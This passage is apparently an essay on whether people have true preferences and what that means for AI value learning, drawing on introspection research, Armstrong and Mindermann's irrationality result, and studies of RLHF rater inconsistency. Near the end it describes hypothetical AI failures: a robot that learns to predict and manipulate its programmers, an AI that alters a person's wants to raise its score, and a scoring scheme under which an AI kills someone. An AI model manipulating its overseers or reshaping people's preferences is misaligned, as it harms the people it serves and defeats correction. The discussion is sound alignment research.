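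| Named a favourite detergent | Memorising words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made more people say "Tide" | They said that they liked the box or that their mother used Tide. About a third accepted that the words might have affected them |
| Rated a teacher's looks and accent from a video | Whether the teacher behaved kindly or harshly | They denied any influence, and some said they disliked him partly because of his accent |

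Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly have caused them. When the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, their explanations are often right. A follow-up to the detergent experiment provides the best evidence that they are guessing. Outsiders predicted which word lists would change which answers. Their predictions closely matched the participants' own guesses but did not correlate with the lists' real effects. The participants seemed to know no more about the causes of their answers than a stranger did. *Awareness of Unawareness* (2011) reports that Nisbett and Wilson expected this to surprise people, who believe they have direct access to their own thinking.

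A commenter who checked the original papers on the shock experiment found that the 1966 article didn't report how participants explained their tolerance. The 1977 review took those explanations from unpublished data and gave no statistics for them. The commenter also pointed out that the pill might have affected only the three people who mentioned it, in which case they would have been right. This would require a very large effect. If the other nine tolerated the same shock as the control group, those three would have to tolerate thirteen times as much to make the group's average four times as high. The objection about missing data is harder to answer. Alexander said that he had taken all the studies from one review because he was lazy, and that as far as he knew, later research had confirmed the same points.

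Some later work suggests that people can introspect better with help. In a choice-blindness experiment, a researcher asks someone to choose between two pictures, secretly swaps them, and asks for the reasons behind the choice. Many people don't notice the swap and explain a choice they never made. According to a reader's comment on IAI's *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 with a trained interviewer who first helped people recall the moment of their decision. The share who noticed the swap rose from 20% to 80%.

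These experiments concern why people chose something, and people can be wrong about that while still knowing what they want. The shopper who can't explain choosing the item on the right may still know that they came in for a nightgown. Schwitzgebel's *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* similarly distinguishes not knowing why one chose a pair of socks from misjudging one's present experience, although he thinks people do both. The shock experiment even relies on a preference that hardly anyone would question, since the pill could matter only because people wanted the unpleasantness to stop. Alexander himself concluded from the studies that mental processes result from "opaque preferences", which are still preferences. At most four days later, he was arguing that people have no true preferences.

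### The cookie and the astronaut

Alexander had also proposed a way to tell a preference from an urge. He imagines being on a diet and tempted by a cookie, and compares that temptation with a boy called Timmy's ambition to be an astronaut.

| Test | The urge to eat the cookie | The wish to be an astronaut |
|---|---|---|
| A button achieves the result at once | With no cookie in sight, he has no urge to press a button that teleports one into his stomach | Timmy presses the button |
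| A button removes the desire | He presses it without hesitation | Timmy avoids it, because he would never become an astronaut |
| A distraction makes him miss the chance | He isn't upset when he remembers | Timmy is angry when he finds out |

He concludes that the urge isn't aimed at bringing about a world in which he eats cookies, because it depends on the cookie being there, whereas Timmy's wish persists when the situation changes.

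The first test underestimates the desire for a cookie, because people mostly want to taste cookies and one that goes straight to the stomach has no taste. A button that put a warm cookie in his mouth might be harder to resist. The second test shows which desires a person approves of, not which ones are stable. As one commenter said, an addict might gladly press a button to stop wanting heroin and yet go to great lengths to get it in any city. The third test relies on anger, which another commenter argued is mainly a signal to other people. An AI that cared only about making paperclips wouldn't get angry if an exploding star destroyed its factories, but it would certainly have a goal.

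Alexander used the test to defend a position he had taken two years earlier in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*. That essay opened with the suggestion that people who complain of akrasia, or acting against their own better judgment, are really doing what they prefer and hiding it. The economist Bryan Caplan had argued something similar about self-control. Alexander sided with the conscious mind, because it could be rational and moral, and dismissed what the unconscious thought. Robin Hanson and others called this biased and said the fair solution was a compromise between the conscious and unconscious minds.

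In 2011 Alexander replied that negotiating makes sense only with intelligent beings. A town could offer tornadoes some fake villages to destroy, but tornadoes don't want to destroy villages and wouldn't keep to the deal. The unconscious, he argued, would likewise go on seeking reward and avoiding punishment whatever the deal. He would still give in to some urges, as foresters burn some land to prevent bigger fires, but not out of fairness. He admitted that he wasn't neutral, since the thoughts he was typing came from his conscious mind. One commenter reported some success at bargaining with the unconscious but had sometimes got away with breaking the deal, which somewhat supports Alexander's view.

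A better objection was that people adopted many of their unconscious goals earlier, for reasons they have since forgotten, so ignoring those goals would mean ignoring something they once thought valuable. Another commenter pointed out that moral principles also depend on unconscious reactions. Someone may adopt the principle of maximizing total happiness, then learn it implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. If they recoil and revise the principle, they have let an unconscious judgment overrule a conscious one.

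The button test is also a problem for "Secrets". Alexander says that endorsed goals like Timmy's behave "to some degree as genuine preferences", because they keep their direction when circumstances change. This contradicts his claim that there are no true preferences. He could try to explain Timmy's wish as he explained the sceptic's opinion about ghosts, by reinforcement, since adults smile when a child says he wants to be an astronaut. But then the wish would be one more tendency, and he would lose his reason for favouring it over the cookie. If the wish guides Timmy in all three tests, some people have at least one true preference.

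He partly closes the gap by saying that conscious preferences have little effect on daily life. His example is someone who believes that helping others matters most but gives much less than half their income to charity. This supports a narrower claim than the one in "Secrets", namely that people have some stable goals, but these control much less of their behaviour than they think.

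## What this means for extracting human values

If people's endorsed goals control little of what they do, their behaviour is a poor guide to what an AI should do for them. One reader complained that Alexander's view didn't help choose a utility function for a Friendly AI. The reader accepted that eliminativism was fine for predicting people, but said it didn't tell anyone what to do.

Alexander replied that evolutionary psychology, which explains human traits by how they helped our ancestors reproduce, doesn't supply a utility function either. But it gives good reasons not to build an AI that looks for a moral law every possible mind would accept and then obeys it. He thought a lot of philosophy progressed by ruling out dead ends until people settled on the truth because they had no alternative left. "Find out what humans prefer and do that" might be another dead end. He doubted that serious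 researchers expected it to be easy, but thought it useful to spell out the difficulties.

TimFreeman thought it was still possible to extract human values. In the comments on *Secrets of the eliminati*, he argued that human preferences are an imperfect abstraction in the same way as "my left hand". Blood flows in and out of the hand, skin flakes off and it has no exact boundary, yet an AI could obviously use the concept. He argued that since people reason usefully about each other's preferences, a machine could too.

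The comparison is a good answer to anyone who says that preferences don't exist at all. It helps a designer less, because the exact edge of a hand rarely matters, while an AI would need to know what someone prefers exactly when that person is divided. Another commenter, Vaniver, said that an AI told to make him do what he wanted would have to ask "which you?", because part of him wanted to eat and part wanted to be thin. Freeman answered that the AI could offer a drug that let him do both and see whether he took it. Vaniver thought an offer could itself do harm, because someone who refused on principle to have their brain's pleasure centres stimulated might be tempted ever after and wish that nobody had asked.

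Vaniver also asked what the AI should do about people who make a scene whenever they don't get their way. Freeman proposed scoring each person's outcome from 0 to 1 and adding the scores, where 0 means that the person and everyone they love are tortured, and 1 means that the person gets everything they want. In his example, Alice is obsessed with a cookie and Bob dislikes Alice.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Total |
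|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the cookie | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Bob gets the cookie | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| There is no cookie and Alice lives | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| There is no cookie and Alice dies | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The AI gives Alice the cookie if there is one. Otherwise, it kills her, because the cookie takes up so much of her scale that her wish to live counts for less than Bob's irritation. Freeman accepted this as a consequence of her fixation.

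In a later reply, which is closer to Alexander's argument, Alice may have no standing desire for cookies and only want to get her way once there is something to fight over. She demands the whole cookie if the AI asks the two of them how to divide it, but both are content with half the dough if it asks each of them separately what they would like in a cookie baked just for them. No single score for going without a cookie fits both cases, and the way the AI asks partly determines what Alice wants.

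### Bob's two sentences

Alexander offered a substitute for true preferences. In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, he imagines asking Bob what punishment would be fair for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Bob says ten years. Later, after forgetting that question, Bob says five years for a fund manager who steals $1,000,000. Per dollar stolen, the homeless man's sentence is 2,000 times as long.

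An equation could reproduce Bob's answers, perhaps with terms for the thief's wealth, how hungry Bob is and whether his local team has won lately. Alexander won't call this equation a preference, because Bob would be horrified by it and have surgery to remove it. He says instead that Bob has a tendency to give each answer, as well as tendencies towards fairness, compassion and consistency. When Bob sees his two answers side by side, he will probably say that he was prejudiced and change them.

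Philosophers call the end of this process reflective equilibrium, in which a person has adjusted their particular judgments and general principles to each other until they agree. Alexander writes that a tendency that has reached it "in your current state" is about as close to a preference as anyone will get, though it still won't motivate anyone automatically.

Bob could reach more than one equilibrium. Readers pointed out that he may have pictured the homeless man with a gun and the manager at a spreadsheet, in which case he might keep both punishments and adopt the principle that violent theft is worse. Another reader wanted Bob's judgments to match those of a copy of him who had considered the same cases in a different order. Alexander's account doesn't guarantee this.

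Alexander also questioned the demand for consistency, the main tendency that pushes people toward reflective equilibrium. In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens an astronomically large harm unless you hand over $5. The threat is almost certainly empty, but multiplying even a tiny probability by that harm seems to favour paying. Alexander suspected that the solution was to relax the demand for consistency. A commenter asked why anyone should then seek reflective equilibrium, since people who don't care about consistency have no reason to revise anything.

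The commenter who had asked about the word "tendency" raised a different problem. Suppose someone slaps himself whenever he sees red, decides on reflection that he shouldn't, and can't stop. The tendency is as stable as any he has, but it would be odd to say that he prefers being slapped. Alexander can avoid this by counting only tendencies that a person endorses. But then identifying someone's preferences requires knowing what he endorses, which an observer can't infer from his behaviour.

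His phrase "in your current state" raises another difficulty, because Bob's equilibrium may last only until he learns something new about prisons. An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition would have to work out where Bob's views would finally settle. One commenter argued that it makes sense to speak of a preference even before any tendency is stable, as long as there is a fact about where reflection would lead. Bob's present answers are weak evidence of where it would lead him, and there may be no single view he would reach.

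### Looking for values in the brain

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute from late 2011, took up the question that year with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked two groups of people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of all participants would have chosen differently under the other wording.

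This is stronger evidence for Alexander than the example of people who flee a fire but refuse cryonics, because those two choices differ in cost and in chance of success. Here the two questions differ only in wording, so no utility function over the numbers of living and dead can fit both answers. Muehlhauser asked in what sense people want states of the world, and compared people with the blue-minimizing robot.

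Muehlhauser also pointed out that the eye reports differences from the surrounding brightness and discards the absolute level. A pair of jeans therefore looks the same in sunshine as in a windowless room, even though it reflects about a million times as much light in sunshine. Brain cells that encode value seem to work in a similar way. Readers objected that people can care about things they don't sense directly, such as whether their bank account holds $2 or $2,000,000. Muehlhauser then narrowed his claim to the one mechanism he had described, which leaves the framing experiment as the stronger part of his case.

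He was more hopeful in *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, from 2012. According to the theory he reported there, three systems in the brain put values on actions, and all three contribute to choice:

- The model-based system predicts where each action will lead and picks the best result.
- The model-free system remembers how well actions have paid off. An animal that has learned to press a lever for cheese goes on pressing after someone poisons the cheese, because the system stores the value of pressing and nothing about cheese.
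- The Pavlovian system approaches pleasant things and withdraws from unpleasant ones. Animals walk towards food even when an experimenter has arranged for it to recede as they approach.

Muehlhauser thought that on reflection he might disown the model-free and Pavlovian systems as crude shortcuts and keep the model-based one, which might contain something like a utility function. On this view, the human brain would contain both Alexander's behaviour-executor and a system that has goals. Muehlhauser admitted that nobody knew whether the model-based system's values were coherent.

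Yudkowsky was suspicious of the answer because it was so convenient. He expected someone to announce afterwards that love and friendship had been in the two discarded systems. A commenter asked where the model-based system gets its ultimate goals, which seems to be the main difficulty. Predicting that poisoned cheese causes sickness is no reason to avoid it unless something already makes sickness bad. Drummond and Niv (2024) write in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, a later introduction to the model-based and model-free systems, that neither is irrational and that both use rational algorithms to find the best course of action. If they are right, throwing out the model-free values would remove more than mistakes.

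### Why behaviour fits opposite values

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that anyone could find out what a system wants without first deciding how to interpret what they found. In *An algorithm with preferences*, which he links to the robot, he distinguishes what a system does, the algorithm it is, and what it wants. Researchers often model a person as an algorithm with a slot for values, so that learning the values means finding out what fills the slot. But a real person's algorithm has no labelled slot, so somebody has to rewrite it as an algorithm with a slot and something to fill it. The robot's program could be rewritten as a routine for destroying a hated colour, or as one for saluting a favourite colour with a beam of light. With blue in the slot, both routines would run identically.

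Commenters on "Secrets" had come across the same difficulty in Connect Four. One asked whether someone who saw enough perfect play, without knowing the rules, could work out that the aim was to get four in a row. Another suggested trying every possible goal, starting with the simplest, until one predicted the moves. A third noticed that every game would end with four in a row, but this wouldn't show whether the player who made the row had won or lost.

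Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the suggested search fails when nobody knows how rational the player is. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns R into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function fit the agent if p(R) equals its policy, a list of what it would do in every situation. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so further watching can't help.

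The blue-minimizing robot fires only when its camera registers blue, and otherwise moves on. Three of the pairs Armstrong and Mindermann describe fit this behavior as follows.

| Planner | Reward for doing what the program does | Reward for doing anything else | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
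| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows the program whatever the rewards are |

All three robots fire at blue and move on otherwise, and they also behave identically to each other with a hologram or an inverting lens. But an AI that wanted to help the robot would treat each one differently. It would keep the laser charged for the rational robot, and it would try to make the anti-rational one spare blue things and shoot at everything else. It could do nothing to help or harm the indifferent one.

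The indifferent planner is in effect Alexander's behaviour-executor. So the robot's behaviour doesn't support his description over the other two, and he can defend it only because he has read the program.

The problem also affects more believable accounts of people. A smoker who wants to be healthy but plans badly behaves exactly like one who wants to be ill and makes the opposite mistakes, because reversing both the planner and the reward always leaves behaviour unchanged.

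When theories fit the same facts, scientists usually choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Suppose that a program reproducing everything a person would do needs a million lines (all these numbers are invented). Any pair that fits must be nearly that long, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour. A useless pair like those in the table needs the same million lines and perhaps ten more. A realistic account must also record which of the person's actions were mistakes and how bad they were, which might take another 50,000 lines. Its opposite needs only a few more to flip the signs. Occam's razor therefore favours the useless pairs and barely separates the realistic account from its opposite.

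The proofs cover the useless pairs and the opposites, for any reasonable programming language. The claim that a realistic account must be longer is unproven but plausible. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state the size of every such error.

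An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation can't supply. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their errors are random. This rules out the anti-rational planner, but an observer who relies on it will mistake people's regular errors for preferences. Other researchers build specific biases into the planner, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, and infer preferences at the same time. People judge each other's motives every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. But those judgments vary between cultures, and a person's view of their own values can change with the order of the questions they are asked.

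Looking inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at the last bet of a poker hand. She holds a full house, and only four tens would beat her, but Bob is playing as though he has them. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a program, the version that wants money would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above half. The version that wants to charm Bob would estimate it from his manner and call when it was below half. The code would show which version she is, but only if the variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and brains don't have labelled variables.

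### A robot that asks its makers

Armstrong returned to the robot in *The blue minimising robot and model splintering*, where it is a surgical machine trained by reward to blast cells that doctors have dyed blue. The robot notices that most blue cells are cancerous, but that some cancer cells have no dye and some healthy ones do. It also gets less reward when it blasts too hard. It concludes that its reward is a rough stand-in for destroying cancer, becomes cautious when destroying blue cells conflicts with destroying cancer, and asks its programmers which they meant.

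The robot repeats this as it learns more. It detects biases in the programmers' answers and begins consulting imagined, less biased versions of them. Eventually it can predict and manipulate the programmers so well that it learns nothing new from their answers, and it becomes permanently cautious. Armstrong says this would happen only if somebody designed the robot to do it. He thinks that might be possible, because people do something similar, though imperfectly.

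This replaces a fixed goal with a procedure for correcting one. Asking the makers works well in the hologram case, because they know the target was cancer. It works less well when the question is what people ultimately want, because the makers then have to answer from their own unsettled tendencies, and the robot needs normative assumptions to decide which of their answers are biased.

### How stable people's answers are

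Developers now train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers or choose between them, and the model is trained to produce answers that would score well. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists three assumptions behind what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues named the "preferentist" approach in 2024: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that fitting AI to data about preferences is a sound way to make it safe. All three presuppose that the data contain preferences.

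In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested how stable such judgments are. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, describing each patient by eight facts, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 choices. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

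On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so about 35% of the time, so most participants were far from guessing. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient, and changed their minds more when the facts were more evenly divided. This consistency counts against a strong reading of Alexander, on which people have no stable preferences. But their choices are least reliable in the hard cases, where an AI would most need guidance.

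Models trained on the least stable participants had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than those trained on the most stable, depending on the type of model. Some people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. An AI should follow their earlier answers if they were getting tired, but their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell from the choices which had happened, and concluded that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

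*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar instability in two existing sets of ratings. In one set, a person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. These percentages come from only three pairs of requests, and they depend on someone's judgment that the requests in each pair meant the same thing.

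Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. The consistent raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so averaging across raters doesn't remove the effect of the inconsistency. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the others would produce a better model.

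They allow that people may have preferences. In their view, a response is more likely to express one if it stays the same over time and when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits their related attitudes. Bob's sentences would stay the same over time but wouldn't fit his related attitudes. These tests allow a preference to be more or less real, whereas Alexander requires a single inner quantity.

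They also assume that the AI doesn't itself change the answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through dealing with AI systems, so a system that learns from their responses is learning preferences it helped to form. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown how this could go wrong even for an AI that is nearly certain what someone wants. Suppose that the person's present life scores 10 by their own values, and that the AI could alter them to want something trivially easy, which would then score 100. By their original values, the altered life would still score 9.5. If the AI assigns a 1% chance to the new want being what counts, altering them has an expected score of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.405, which is more than 10, so the AI alters them.
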